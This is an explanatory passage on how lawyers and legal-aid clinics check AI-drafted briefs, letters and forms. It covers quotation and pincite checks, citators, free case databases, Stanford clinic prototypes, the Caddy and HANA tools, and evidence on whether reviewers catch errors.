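To check a quotation, the reviewer searches the opinion for a few of its distinctive words and compares the two texts word by word. The quotation passes if the wording is identical, apart from changes marked with brackets or ellipses, and if the words are the court's own, not those of a dissenting judge or a party. Ehrlich points out that lawyers rarely needed a separate step for this in the past, because whoever quoted a decision had normally copied the words out of it. An AI draft may contain quotations that nobody has ever compared with the opinion.

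The quotation from *Bandari* passes. The one from *Kamalthas* fails because the sentence is not in that opinion but in another Ninth Circuit decision, *Shrestha v. Holder*. *Kamalthas* does support the general point, so the lawyer could remove the quotation marks and paraphrase, or read *Shrestha* and cite that. The judges in *LNU* did not accept as an excuse for the misquotation that the sentence was in *Shrestha* or that *Kamalthas* supported the general point.

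The reviewer also checks each pincite, and passes it if the cited page contains the quoted words or the passage that supports the sentence. The words from *Bandari* are on page 1166, not 1167, so she corrects the number. *Eduardo* had no pincite, so she would have sent it back even if the case had existed. A quotation can be exact and cite the correct page but still misrepresent the decision as a whole.

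### Read the opinion

The reviewer now has to read the decision to judge whether it supports the sentence in the draft. A librarian's column in Colorado Lawyer (2024), a state bar journal, calls reading every cited case a time-consuming step that no tool will eliminate. She needs to read at least the facts, the question the court had to decide, its answer, and the whole discussion of the cited point. The citation passes if a sceptical opponent who read the same pages would agree that the court decided what the draft claims, rather than merely mentioned the subject.

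*Singh* fails here. It is a real Ninth Circuit immigration decision with the right name, number and year, but it concerned whether to excuse a late request to reopen a case. It does not discuss when a judge may disbelieve an applicant. The opinion mentions that the applicant was found not credible and that his earlier lawyer had at first failed to submit complete translations. A reviewer who searched the opinion for "credible" and "translation" would therefore find both words and might approve the citation.

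The sentence citing *Bandari* also needs a change. The judges were describing a minor inconsistency in *otherwise consistent* testimony. The draft quotes them exactly but omits that condition, so it overstates what the court decided.

Reading does not resolve every doubt, since some inaccuracies are hard to distinguish from poor legal reasoning, as the judges in *LNU* acknowledged. Plainer errors also occur outside AI drafts. The *LNU* order cites the Stanford test of legal research tools but swaps the hallucination rates of the Westlaw and Lexis products. The study is real and contains both numbers, so a reviewer would notice the mistake only by opening the study.

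### Check later treatment with a citator

A decision can support a sentence in the filing but no longer be the law, so lawyers check it in a citator, an index of the later documents that cite a case, with labels for how they treated it. *Federal Caselaw*, from Jenkins Law Library, explains that the reviewer can open Westlaw's citator, KeyCite, by typing "KC:" before the citation in the main search box, and Lexis's citator, Shepard's, by typing "shep:". She can also open the citator from the case itself.

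The University of San Diego's *Citators* (2025), a set of teaching slides, tells students to look in two places. The direct history covers what happened to the same case on appeal. The negative citing cases are decisions in other disputes that overruled or criticised it. Coloured symbols summarise the results:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| KeyCite red flag | No longer good law on at least one point |
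| KeyCite orange flag | May be unsound because it relied on an invalid earlier decision |
| KeyCite yellow flag | Some negative treatment, but not reversed or overruled |
| Shepard's red stop sign | Negative treatment |
| Shepard's orange symbol | Later documents question its validity |
| Shepard's yellow triangle | Possible negative treatment |

A citator's symbol applies to the whole case, but the draft cites the case for one point. Librarians at the University of San Diego therefore tell students who see a red flag to find out which point is no longer good law. The citation passes this step if no later decision or statute has undone the point the draft cites it for. A citator does not show whether the case ever supported that point, so *Singh* could pass.

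The draft relies on *Bandari* for a rule that Congress changed in the REAL ID Act of 2005. For applications filed since May of that year, an immigration judge may rely on an inconsistency even if it does not go to the heart of the claim. Mr. K. applied in 2021, so the new rule governs his case. A reviewer who opened *Shrestha* to correct the *Kamalthas* quotation would find the new rule explained there, along with a remark that trivial inconsistencies with no bearing on truthfulness still should not count. The draft's argument may still work, but it would need to cite different authority.

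Citators are less reliable than their reputation suggests. LLRX's *Is it a “Good” Case?* (2019) describes Paul Hellyer's 2018 study of 357 instances in which at least one of three citators had labelled a later decision's treatment of a case as negative. KeyCite, Shepard's and Bloomberg Law's BCite all agreed that the treatment was negative in only 53 of them. Some of the disagreement came from false alarms, but when Hellyer read the opinions, he found that KeyCite and Shepard's had each missed or mislabelled about a third of the negative treatments, and BCite more than two-thirds. The Supreme Court had overruled the earlier case in four of the instances, and each citator gave at least one of those four a milder label. The sample excluded treatments that all three citators missed, so the true error rates may be higher. The products have also changed since the study.

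Legal Tech Monitor's *Filevine Takes On Shepard's and KeyCite* (September 2026) reports a smaller comparison. For one mortgage case, Westlaw listed 28 reported opinions with negative treatment and Lexis listed 13, with an overlap of about 41%. If that is a share of all the opinions found by either service, about 12 were on both lists, and Lexis had only one that Westlaw lacked. This is weak evidence about either service because it covers a single case and comes from coverage of a rival product's launch. Hellyer's results are reason enough to read the most recent citing decisions for any case the argument depends on, and to run a second citator if the office has one.

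### Compare the facts with the record

For each factual claim, the reviewer opens the transcript, exhibit or decision that should contain it. The claim passes if the draft states the fact as the document does, without a stronger verb or a missing qualification. This check catches invented and altered facts, but it does not show whether a witness was right or whether other evidence contradicts the testimony.

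In the invented case, Mr. K. names the wrong district on page 42 of the transcript and corrects himself on page 47, only after the government's lawyer has shown him his written application, so "at once" has to be deleted. The immigration judge's decision also cites the two different dates he gave for his arrest as a reason for disbelieving him. The first sentence of the drafted paragraph is therefore incomplete, and the testimony may not have been "otherwise consistent" as *Bandari* requires. The hearing had no translation error, so the sentence citing *Singh* would not belong in the brief even if a better case supported it.

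The reviewer has to repeat part of this step whenever an AI system revises the text, because the revision can change how the facts are stated. Ehrlich suggests using the compare function in Word, which marks every difference between two versions. The reviewer can then check any change that nobody asked for against the record.

### Look for adverse authority and missing arguments

For this step the reviewer runs her own search, preferably with an open question rather than a request for support. She can look through the decisions that cite the main cases, read the governing statute and consult a treatise. Diaz's *Checklists and Workflows for AI-Assisted Legal Research* lists things to look for: contrary authority, recent amendments, pending legislation and controlling authority that the tool never mentioned. It also recommends working down from the general rules of procedure to the court's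 local rules and the judge's standing orders, on the court's official site.

This check has no clear standard for passing. The reviewer can reasonably stop when new searches keep returning the same decisions, although she may still have missed something. In Mr. K.'s case, she would add the 2005 statute, which the government will certainly cite. She might also notice that Mr. K. explained his slip at the hearing and that the draft doesn't address whether the judge considered his explanation.

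### Record who checked what

The reviewer writes down the result for each item on the list. Diaz's minimum includes which sources she verified and how, which she did not verify and why, the date, and the databases and citators she used. The record for the invented paragraph might look like this:

| Item | Checked against | Result | By |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bandari*, quotation and page | Opinion, Westlaw | Words correct, page is 1166, condition omitted | R.T., Oct 5 |
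| *Bandari*, current law | KeyCite, REAL ID Act, *Shrestha* | Old rule: rewrite | R.T., Oct 5 |
| *Singh* | Opinion, Westlaw | Different subject: delete | R.T., Oct 5 |
| *Eduardo* | Westlaw, Lexis | No such case: delete | R.T., Oct 5 |
| *Kamalthas* | Opinion, Westlaw | Words not in opinion: paraphrase | R.T., Oct 5 |
| Correction, transcript at 42 | Transcript, 40–48 | Comes later, after prompting: rewrite | M.O., Oct 6 |
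| Country reports | Not checked | Exhibit missing from the file | M.O., Oct 6 |

The last line is the most useful one to a supervising lawyer. A note that someone "checked the cites" would have hidden it.

An associate's record can show a partner where the problems are, but at least in the Ninth Circuit, a partner who signs the filing must also read the cited cases herself. Sethi and Rounds said that their firm required its brief writers to check all their citations, and that they did not normally vet the citations themselves. The judges called this "an extraordinary confession". In their view, whoever submits a filing must read the authorities it cites, and leaving the substantive cite-check to subordinates is no excuse.

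### Why a clean cite-check is not enough

If the lawyer makes every correction in the table, the paragraph will cite real cases accurately and state the current rule. But its argument will still cover only the district and will not address the two arrest dates, so the court could accept every sentence and still uphold the judge's finding.

Citation checks compare one sentence at a time with one source. An argument also depends on whether it answers the other side's reasons, whether the facts of the cited cases resemble the client's, and whether the conclusion follows. An AI system or a hurried lawyer can write individually correct statements that together meet none of these requirements.

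Jodi Swick and Jarrett Ganer, partners at the law firm McDowell Hetherington, describe several such filings in Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Filings Show Lawyers Must Do More Than Check Citations* (2026). One opponent's brief cited real cases correctly, but its arguments rested on unproven facts and referred to a lawyer's declaration that did not exist. Another opponent took all his authorities from Swick and Ganer's own earlier briefs and asserted the opposite conclusion, without page references. A third sued their client for breaking terms that were not in the contract.

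A full check would have caught some of these errors. A reviewer can find the missing declaration and the invented contract terms by opening the record. The borrowed authorities are harder to catch, because each case is real and on the right subject, and the reviewer has to work out whether it can support the opposite conclusion. A checklist can't settle which facts to stress, what to concede or how the opponent will reply, so someone who knows the case has to reread the corrected draft as the opponent would.

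Swick and Ganer are describing their opponents' work, and they inferred from the text that AI had written it. They do not name the cases. Their examples make it plausible that such filings occur but do not show how common they are. Their broader point does not depend on whether AI wrote the drafts. Under the California bar's guidance, which the judges in *LNU* quote, competence likewise requires more than finding and removing false AI output.

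### Free and paid databases

A reviewer can do much of this procedure without paying database fees. CourtListener, run by the non-profit Free Law Project, lets a person look up one citation at a time (Free Law Project, 2024). Duke's librarians also suggest Google Scholar and Harvard's Caselaw Access Project for the full text of opinions, though each lacks some periods and jurisdictions. With these tools, a reviewer can usually confirm that a published decision exists, read the opinion and check quotations against it.

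Free sources are weaker for the other steps. CourtListener lacks some real decisions, and Liu and colleagues found that about 20% of the opinions their software retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. A reviewer with the same copies could not have checked pincites to those opinions. CourtListener also did not show whether a decision was still good law. A reviewer without a citator can search for later decisions that mention the case, but she has to read them and judge for herself how they treated it.

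Unpublished decisions are especially hard to check because lawyers often cite them by a Westlaw number, such as "2022 WL 4637582", which a person without Westlaw may be unable to look up. Practice Source's *Two Solutions for Hallucinated Citations to Unpublished Cases* reports, from a quick review, that most recent filings in one public database of AI errors included at least one fake citation in this format. In federal appeals, a party who cites an unpublished decision that is not in a publicly accessible database must already supply a copy. The post proposes a similar rule for trial courts, which would help opponents and judges and force the drafter to find the decision before filing.

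The Free Law Project is trying to close both gaps. In April 2026 it announced that it was scanning printed reporters to make CourtListener complete, with a goal of 2.5 million pages by the autumn (Price, 2026, *Free Law Project is Scanning America's Case Law*). It is also building a free citator. Gao (2025), in *Citator Expert Annotation Project*, reported that 30 volunteer experts had worked through more than 180 Supreme Court decisions containing over 7,600 citations to create an answer key for testing it. At least two experts read each decision, and a third breaks ties. Some citations still remain "ambiguous", which suggests that part of the disagreement between commercial citators reflects real uncertainty about what later courts meant.

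Until such a tool is ready, lawyers can usually get free access to a citator through a law library. Texas residents can use Fastcase, a commercial case law database, with a free library account, and can use Westlaw and Lexis at the state library. The Jenkins law library in Philadelphia has all three main citators on its computers. A lawyer without a subscription can do the free steps at her desk, then take a short list of unresolved citations, page numbers and treatment checks to the library.

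Canada has one free database, CanLII, that covers all its courts. The Federation of Law Societies of Canada maintains it, and Liu and colleagues describe it as generally complete for decisions after 2001. If a recent Canadian decision is not there, the reviewer has strong grounds to think it does not exist. In a 2025 case, Ontario's human rights tribunal said that checking whether AI-cited cases exist takes only "a simple search on CanLII". American judges cannot reasonably assume that the check is that simple for someone without a legal database subscription.

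LawNow, a Canadian public legal information site, also tells readers to ask whether the source concerns the right issue and jurisdiction and whether it is current. If a CanLII search finds no match for a decision dated before 2001, that is weaker evidence that the decision does not exist than it would be for a later one, and the reviewer may need to use a law library.

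## How are forms and letters checked in a legal clinic?

A letter to a landlord may cite one or two statutes, and a court form may cite nothing, so most steps of a cite-check don't apply. The facts come mainly from the client, so someone has to ask her the right questions before anyone can check the document against her answers.

Clinics also file briefs. In 2025, fabricated citations reached an English court in a case run by Haringey Law Centre, a London charity. In forms and letters, however, an omission can do as much harm as a fabrication, and it is harder to notice.

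The volume of work is also much higher. Stanford Legal Design Lab's *Demand Letter AI* (2025) reports that the Legal Aid Society of San Bernardino, in California, helps 9,000 to 10,000 people a year through its telephone line, and that an estimated 15,000 more calls never get through. Johnson's *Generative Artificial Intelligence with a Human Touch* reports that at The Legal Aid Society, a different organisation in New York, three supervising lawyers and 15 paralegals answered about 17,000 calls from tenants in a year, or more than 5,600 for each supervising lawyer. People who may never have seen the form before therefore do much of the first checking in a clinic.

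Errors in forms and letters can stay hidden for a long time. A landlord who receives a letter that leaves out a request has no reason to point out the omission. *AI for Legal Help 2026 Class Report* (Hagan and Al Haider, 2026) gives the example of software that screens criminal records to see which charges a person can have cleared. The client never sees the result, so if it is wrong, she may find out months later, when a court rejects her petition and it is too late to correct the error.

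### A letter from interview to signature

In late 2024 and early 2025, Stanford students built a chatbot to help the San Bernardino lawyers with reasonable accommodation letters. Tenants with disabilities use these letters to ask their landlords for changes, such as permission to keep a dog in a building that bans pets. Before the project, tenants told their story to an intake worker and again to a lawyer, often days later. Many then wrote the letter themselves from a template, and the lawyers did not always have time to review it thoroughly. It is fairer to compare an AI draft with those letters than with ones a lawyer had ample time to write and check.

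In the students' design, an intake worker still screens the caller. A chatbot called "Sofia" then interviews the caller for 10 to 15 minutes and drafts a letter in the organisation's usual format. A lawyer receives the draft with a transcript or summary of the interview and must approve the letter before it goes out.

Ms. D., an invented client, uses a clinic that adds a student check to that process. Early in her interview, she says she has an anxiety disorder and wants to keep a dog that helps her with it. Later she mentions a bad knee and asks for a parking space nearer her door. The draft is polite and well organised but asks only for the parking space.

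The intake worker heard Ms. D. explain in her own words why she was calling, before any software was involved. If the worker's note reads "landlord says the dog must go", the clinic has a second record of the request that does not depend on the chatbot. The worker may never see the letter, so the note helps only if it stays with the file.

The student has more time than anyone else to compare the letter with the transcript, the lease and the landlord's messages. If he checks each sentence of the letter against the transcript, he will find invented or altered facts. Every sentence in Ms. D.'s letter will pass this check, even though the letter omits the dog. To find that omission, he has to list each thing she asked for in the transcript and look for it in the letter. He may not know what the interview should have covered, such as whether she has a doctor who can confirm her condition.

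The supervising lawyer can see legal problems that the student and the client would miss. She knows that "service animal" and "emotional support animal" are different legal categories and that using the wrong term may weaken the request. In Stanford's tests, lawyers suggested adding an offer to supply a doctor's note. A 2026 version of the tool let tenants choose how long the landlord had to reply, and distressed test users demanded changes within 24 hours. The legal aid partner pointed out that setting the deadline was a legal decision, and the students removed the option.

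The supervising lawyer has probably not spoken to Ms. D. since the interview. If the lawyer gets only the draft and a summary that the same model wrote, both may leave out the dog. A full transcript takes longer to read, but it gives the lawyer information that the model didn't select. A one-line note from the intake worker would too.

Only Ms. D. knows whether the letter asks for what she wanted, and whether the facts in it are true as well as consistent with the record of what she said. But she cannot judge the legal wording and may assume that the professionals left out the dog for a good reason, so she will probably say yes if the clinic asks her whether the letter looks all right. The clinic is more likely to find the omission if someone first asks her what she wants the landlord to do, and then goes through the letter with her.

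### The missing support animal

Ms. D.'s letter follows the pattern of a failure that Stanford students found in the 2026 version of the tool. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a long interview could exceed it. Hagan and Al Haider describe how a tenant's early request for an emotional support animal could then be left out of the finished letter, which instead dealt with something the tenant raised later. No error message appeared, and the letter still read as fluent and professional.

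The 2025 project had already made completeness one of its four standards for a good letter, along with legal accuracy, proper structure and tone, and no invented content. A complete letter had to state the accommodation, connect it to the disability and cite the legal right to it. A letter that asked only for Ms. D.'s parking space could meet all of these requirements, because they don't cover whether a letter includes everything the client asked for.

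The San Bernardino lawyers judged the 2025 drafts to be about 80% to 90% ready to send. This suggests the drafts needed little rewriting, but it is a poor guide to whether they were safe to send. The remaining 10% to 20% could be a phrase the lawyer would not have used or the reason the client called. The students also tested the tool on simulated clients, so the lawyers were not comparing the drafts with what real tenants needed.

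The 2026 students changed how the tool stored information. Instead of drafting from the whole conversation, it now extracts the key facts into a structured record as the client gives them, and writes the letter from that record. For Ms. D., a reviewer might compare the two like this:

| Field in the record | Client's answer | In the draft letter? |
|---|---|---|
| First request | Keep a dog despite the no-pets rule | No |
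| Reason | Anxiety disorder | No |
| Second request | Parking space near the door | Yes |
| Reason | Knee injury | Yes |
| Landlord's reply so far | Refused the dog by text message | No |
| Doctor's confirmation | Blank | No |

The record makes omissions easier to see, since a blank field is more noticeable than a missing paragraph. It is also short enough for a volunteer to read back to the client by telephone. But the model can miss or distort a fact when it fills in the record, and the letter will then match the faulty record, so someone still has to check the record against the interview or with the client.

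Hagan and Al Haider do not report how often requests disappeared before or after the change, so the structured record is a sensible design but has not been shown to work. A larger context window would make requests less likely to disappear in this way, but a model could still leave out something in its input, as the Lexis tool did when it omitted that a court had struck down the Missouri camping law.

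The same students traced other bad letters to a safeguard they had inherited from the earlier prototype. It was meant to end the conversation when a message met certain conditions, but it sometimes did so before the tenant had given all her information. A lawyer who corrected only the letter would leave the fault in place for the next client. The students also concluded that staff should review the conversations as well as the letters, because a chatbot might give a tenant legal advice or collect sensitive details that never appear in the letter.

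National Debtline, a British debt advice service, has tested AI for letters that confirm what an adviser told a client by telephone. Money Advice Trust's *Harnessing AI to transform confirmation of advice letters* explains that the charity wanted to replace standard templates with letters that reflect each conversation and draw on call transcripts and client records. Clients may find these letters more useful, but a reviewer has more new text to check than in a template with a few changed fields.

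### A sworn statement the client cannot check

In 2026, another Stanford team worked on the motion to set aside, which asks a court to reopen an eviction case that the tenant lost by missing a deadline or a hearing. The tenant has to explain in a sworn declaration why she missed it. She may be locked out within days, and she could lose the motion and her home if the filing contains a false statement or an invented citation.

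The team split the document into a legal argument and the tenant's account of what happened. Lawyers write and approve the argument and its citations in advance, and the software only selects a template. The model writes the account, and every sentence must trace back to a fact the tenant gave or a document she uploaded. The reviewer then checks that the software chose the right template and compares the account with its sources. Tracing each sentence to a source catches unsupported statements, but it does not show whether the account omits anything that would help the tenant.

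The legal aid partner had hoped that tenants could use the tool alone. But when the team tested how it could fail, stressed users tended to trust its polished output. A frightened tenant who is not a lawyer does not know what to verify and cannot tell whether her declaration gives the court enough reason to reopen the case. The team therefore redesigned the tool for trained staff, who check the draft for the tenant.

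The evidence for this decision is informal. Hagan and Al Haider don't report how many users trusted bad output, and many testers were educated people acting as tenants in a university classroom. But the testers seemed ready to accept the drafts even in those calm conditions, and there is little reason to expect a tenant facing a lockout to be more careful. The team accepted the argument that a flawed tool is better than no help as a reason to build the tool and measure its benefits, but not as a reason to release it unsupervised when the team could predict its failures.

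A poor question can also cause omissions, whether or not AI is used. Johnson describes tenants in New York City who go to housing court to answer a claim for unpaid rent. Most of those without lawyers answer orally, and the clerk typically asks something like why they did not pay. A tenant may reply that she lost her job and not mention that her heating has been broken all winter. A form that recorded her reply accurately would still leave out a possible defence.

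### The eviction-notice checker

A landlord usually has to give the tenant a written notice before suing to evict her. If the notice has a missing or incorrect field, the tenant may have a defence. A third Stanford team built a tool for volunteers at eviction clinics. A volunteer would upload the notice and receive a list of possible defects.

The first version used pattern matching, which searches for wording or formats that a programmer has specified. This kept client data on the clinic's own system and forced the students to write an exact definition of each defect. But its accuracy stalled at around 20%. Hagan and Al Haider do not say whether this is the share of defects it found or the share of its decisions that were correct, though either would be too low for a clinic to rely on.

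The next version used a language model with a written rubric for each defect. Each rubric specifies the kind of check, the statute that applies, what should and should not trigger a warning, and which text the model must quote word for word from the notice as evidence. For example, a California notice demanding unpaid rent must include the telephone number of the person who collects the rent. The tool might report that the number is missing, cite the statute and quote the paragraph on how to pay.

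A volunteer can catch an invented passage in seconds by comparing that quotation with the notice. The quotation cannot prove that the number is missing, because the number might appear elsewhere on the page. To confirm this kind of defect, the volunteer has to read the whole notice. The tool also gives a reason and a quotation when it marks a field as correct, so a supervising lawyer can check those results as well as the defects it flagged.

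The students found this version promising, but the report gives no accuracy figure for it. Any such figure should be treated with caution, partly because two experienced reviewers who labelled the same set of artificial notices disagreed with each other about as often as either disagreed with the model. Neither reviewer's labels could therefore serve as the answer key, and the students concluded that experts would have to settle the disputed notices before further changes to the prompts could help. Similarly, when a supervising lawyer overrules a volunteer, another lawyer might disagree with the supervisor.

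The team argued, using hypothetical figures, that a tool with 70% accuracy and compulsory review by a lawyer is safer than one with 95% accuracy and no review. If each tool makes one decision on each of 100 notices, the first makes 30 mistakes and the second makes five. The argument therefore holds only if the lawyer catches at least 26 of the 30, and compulsory review does not guarantee that.

The students also realised late in the project that they had concentrated on the wrong document, the notice. Its main use is to help a volunteer complete the UD-105, the California form on which a tenant answers an eviction claim. Some defences come from defects in the notice, but most come from other sources, especially the tenant's own account. A volunteer could check every line of the notice and still miss a defence on the UD-105 because nobody had asked the tenant about repairs.

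### Five tests before a pilot

None of the five tools from the 2026 course was ready for wide release that summer. The other two were a telephone system for housing intake and the software for screening criminal records. To decide whether a tool was ready even for a limited trial, the instructors set five tests, which they called gates:

| Test | What the tool has to show |
|---|---|
| Performance and accuracy | Its error rates are known from comparison with answers that experts have reviewed |
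| Usability and equity | The intended users can finish the task, whatever their language, literacy or access to technology |
| Human oversight and safety | A person controls every decision that could harm someone, and the tool hands over doubtful cases |
| Adoption and change management | The organisation has an owner for the tool, trained staff and a place for it in their work |
| Sustainability and maintenance | Staff who are not engineers can update the legal content, and the organisation can afford to run it |

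Hagan and Al Haider suggest that a tool should pass the first three tests before a clinic tries it on real cases, and the last two before the clinic uses it regularly. The order matters because testers cannot judge whether a tool is usable until they know its answers are right. One team ran the tests in parallel, found an error in its legal rules during a usability test, and lost about two weeks redoing work it thought was finished. The teams scored lowest on maintenance.

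The lawyers could recognise a good letter or a correct form but could not give the students a checklist for one, so the students had to spend hours going through examples with them to work out the standards. Any reviewer can learn the steps of cite-checking from a library guide, but a clinic that wants students to check letters consistently will probably have to write its own standards first.

The faults that testing found also depended on who did the testing. The students building the telephone system first tested it on invented callers and then on volunteers playing those callers. When the partner's paralegals tried it, the Spanish version broke down, and the system misdirected some cases and rejected a caller too early. The earlier tests had shown none of these faults. Specialist lawyers had no trouble with the criminal-record tool, but lawyers from other fields got stuck at once because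 the tool was designed for people who could read a criminal-history report. Volunteers and students are more like the lawyers from other fields than the specialists.

The telephone team also learned not to average serious failures with minor ones. In its final scoring system, a call that turned away an eligible person failed, no matter how pleasant the voice was. A clinic could judge letters the same way and fail a draft that leaves out the client's main request, even if a lawyer considered it 90% ready.

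### Evidence from working services

In *Generative AI and Legal Aid*, Chien and Kim (2025) reported what they believed to be the first field study of lawyers using generative AI. They released a draft in March 2024, so the study covers early tools. They gave 91 people in legal aid access to paid AI products for one to two months, and a randomly chosen group also received examples from colleagues, office hours and other help. Afterwards, 90% of participants said they were more productive. This figure is self-reported, and it doesn't measure how many errors reached clients.

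Chien and Kim thought that tools built under the direction of legal aid lawyers might extend services much further than giving AI to the lawyers themselves. They proposed a voluntary seal of approval for legal aid bots. A seal could show that a bot usually gives correct answers, but it would not help a tenant recognise a wrong one. The Stanford team working on sworn declarations later switched from a tool for the public to one for staff.

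At Citizens Advice, a network of charities in England and Wales, a supervisor checks AI-drafted answers before advisers see them. Trainee advisers use the AI assistant, Caddy, while helping clients. Stanford Legal Design Lab's *How AI is Augmenting Human-Led Legal Advice at Citizens Advice* describes the process. The adviser types a question, and Caddy searches two trusted sources, the government's website and the charity's own guidance, and drafts an answer with links. A supervisor approves or rejects the draft with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and can add comments. According to the software's documentation, *Introducing Caddy*, advisers see only approved answers or, when an answer is rejected, the supervisor's comments.

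*Caddy*, a summary from the UK government's Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, which helped to develop the Caddy tool, reports that 80% of the tool's answers in a randomised trial were good enough for supervisors to pass on without revision. Supervisors therefore stopped or changed about one answer in five, which is strong evidence that their check was worth having. The summary also reports that advisers with Caddy were twice as likely to feel confident about their advice and 1.5 times as likely to resolve the client's problem. The second result is more useful because an adviser can be confident and wrong.

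The 80% is the share of answers that supervisors approved, although the Stanford account treats it as the share that were correct. A supervisor may approve a wrong answer, or reject a correct one because it is vague. To find the true error rate, someone would have to recheck a sample of the approved answers, and neither account reports that anyone did. The supervisor also sees the adviser's question but not the client. If the adviser leaves out that the client is a student, the supervisor may approve an answer that is wrong for students.

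Some answers were rejected because the questions were vague, and others because the two sources did not cover some specialised questions about welfare and debt. The charity planned to add sources, train advisers to ask better questions and let Caddy ask for missing details. The last change seems especially promising because it deals with omissions before anyone drafts an answer.

Some advisers did not want to wait for a supervisor. Citizens Advice considered letting experienced advisers approve low-risk answers themselves, and building a bank of approved answers that would need no further review. *Building Caddy* (2025), from the Scottish Council for Voluntary Organisations, reports answers that Stuart Pearson of Citizens Advice gave to audience questions at one of the council's events. He defended the supervisor's role as a crucial safeguard but expected to automate answers that proved consistently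 correct. He also said the review keeps Caddy within the rules on immigration advice, because an accredited supervisor validates each answer. A bank of approved answers could save repeated work on settled questions, but somebody would have to withdraw answers when the law changed, and advisers would still have to recognise which answer fitted the client.

In New York, Columbia Law School's clinic and The Legal Aid Society chose to send only some questions to supervisors. Their tool, HANA (Housing Access Navigator Assistant), helps paralegals on the tenant helpline. It runs on a version of ChatGPT instructed to use only material that the organisation's housing experts have written or approved. One of its documents lists subjects on which a paralegal must consult a supervising lawyer. In an example from Johnson, the caller's problem involved unpaid rent, the right to take over a relative's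 tenancy and a disability. Disability was on the list, so HANA displayed a message in bold telling the paralegal to contact her supervisor.

Paralegals decide whether HANA's answer fits the caller before using it, and can then have it write a follow-up email in the caller's language. A colleague who speaks that language checks any translation before it goes out. During the rollout, paralegals used HANA to help more than 1,200 callers, and 32% of callers received a follow-up email. Callers can consult these emails later, but any mistakes also remain in writing. Housing experts review the tool's accuracy every week, and its developers have tried to provoke bad answers by asking what to do after stepping on a rusty nail, or how a tenant can evict her landlord.

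HANA's arrangement makes sense for a helpline with five paralegals to each supervising lawyer, but it has a weakness that Caddy's does not. The message to consult a supervisor appears only if the paralegal enters the fact that should trigger it. If the caller does not mention her disability and the paralegal does not ask, the conversation may never reach a lawyer. Johnson reports no error rate for the answers or emails, so his results do not show how often this happens. The weekly reviews could help measure it if the experts also listened to a sample of calls and looked for questions that should have gone to a supervisor.

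### Whether students should use AI at all

Clinics also train students, and some clinical teachers think that AI drafting interferes with this. In *The Legal Imitation Game*, Karr and Schultz (2024) consider three aims of clinical teaching, including preparing students for practice and teaching them to question injustice in the legal system. They think AI contributes little to the first aim because a student who asks for a finished brief does not learn the analysis behind it. They argue that AI conflicts with the second because a few wealthy companies control the technology, its development has relied on poorly paid labour, and its output tends to reproduce existing patterns.

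Their third aim is client-centred lawyering, in which the client takes part in decisions about her own case. Karr and Schultz argue that students who use AI learn the opposite habit, because they type a question and receive a confident answer without trying to see the problem from the client's point of view. They also warn of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it. They still want clinics to teach students about AI and its effects, but do not think students need to use it on client work to learn this.

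Part of Karr and Schultz's argument is dated. In their experience, AI systems did not ask for more information, but the Stanford chatbots interview clients at length, and one partner praised a chatbot for not moving on until the user gave a complete answer. Karr and Schultz's concern about learning has held up better. If a chatbot conducts Ms. D.'s interview and drafts her letter, the student gets no practice asking the questions that would reveal what both of them left out.

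In *The Silver Lining* (*Clinical Law Review*, autumn 2025), Knight argues for supervised use of AI. He is mainly concerned with "emergent writers", students whose education or work has given them little practice in clear professional writing. He thinks a teacher can help them question an AI draft, connect it to the client's situation and adapt its tone to different readers. He accepts that strong writers may not need this help, and that AI cannot replace editing a document for a particular client.

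Knight compares AI's potential benefit to that of *Sesame Street*, citing research that found better school performance among children who could receive the programme. The comparison makes it plausible that a new technology could help people whom ordinary teaching has served poorly. But research on young children and television does not show that law students write better after using AI, and trials with law students are more relevant to that question. Knight's proposal also depends heavily on the teacher's attention, because the students who would gain most from a fluent draft may be the least able to find its errors.

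Hundreds of law students volunteer each year at Community Legal Aid, a clinic at the University of Windsor in Ontario. When the clinic's lawyers noticed students relying on AI for research and letters, they told them, "Do not use what you cannot correct." Bahgat (2024), in *Efficacy versus efficiency*, explains that an experienced lawyer can spot basic errors in AI output but a student may not. The clinic discourages students from starting with AI and sends them to the legislation and cases first. Students who do use AI must check all the work against the relevant legislation and confirm the status of any cases. The clinic also added AI to the confidentiality and commitment agreements that students sign.

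Other clinics let the teacher decide whether students may use AI. In spring 2024, a Stanford clinic on technology and innovation barred generative AI from assignments unless students first got express approval, according to Stanford Law School's *Clinic, Law School, and University AI Policies and Syllabus Language*. National Law Review's *Ready On Day One* (2026) also accepts that some clinics will decide against AI for a particular matter or group of clients. Where students do use it, the article recommends that they design their own checks, including checks for omissions and for drafts that only look complete.

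Johnson doubts that prohibitions work, because overworked advocates already use AI and will keep using whatever helps them. He would rather give them a well-built tool with safeguards. This is a reasonable argument for offering an approved tool, but it leaves open how beginners should use one. A clinic can forbid students to submit AI drafts they have not checked and still let them use AI for parts of the work they understand.

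The Windsor rule is useful here because it applies to a particular student and task. A first-year volunteer who interviewed Ms. D. can correct the names, dates and events in her letter, but probably not the legal argument or the deadline for the landlord's reply, so a lawyer should supply those parts. The rule is less helpful for omissions, since a student can think he could correct everything on the page without knowing what is missing. He would be more likely to notice omissions if he interviewed the client and listed her requests himself before opening the draft.

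## Do reviewers catch the errors?

To measure how well lawyers check AI drafts, a researcher has to know in advance what errors the drafts contain. She could plant mistakes, called seeded errors, in AI-written briefs, such as a fabricated case, an altered quotation, a misstated holding or a missing exception. Practising lawyers would then review the briefs with their usual databases and deadlines. If a brief contained 20 seeded errors and a lawyer found 12, the lawyer's detection rate would be 60%. The researcher would also need a separate rate for each type of error, because a lawyer might find every fabricated case but none of the missing exceptions.

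A non-exhaustive search in October 2026 found no study that had tested lawyers in this way. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) describes the same gap. Existing studies of legal AI measure how often the tools fail, but not how likely someone is to catch the failure. Liu and colleagues inserted errors into 1,300 excerpts from briefs to test software, and these excerpts could also be used to test lawyers.

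Everyday practice cannot show what share of errors reviewers catch. People outside the office rarely hear about a fabricated case that a reviewer finds and deletes, and a missed one becomes public only if an opponent or a judge notices it. Sanctions decisions therefore show that some errors get past reviewers, but not what share. Approval figures, such as the 80% for Caddy's answers, don't measure detection either, because, as Williams points out, a high figure may reflect a lenient reviewer.

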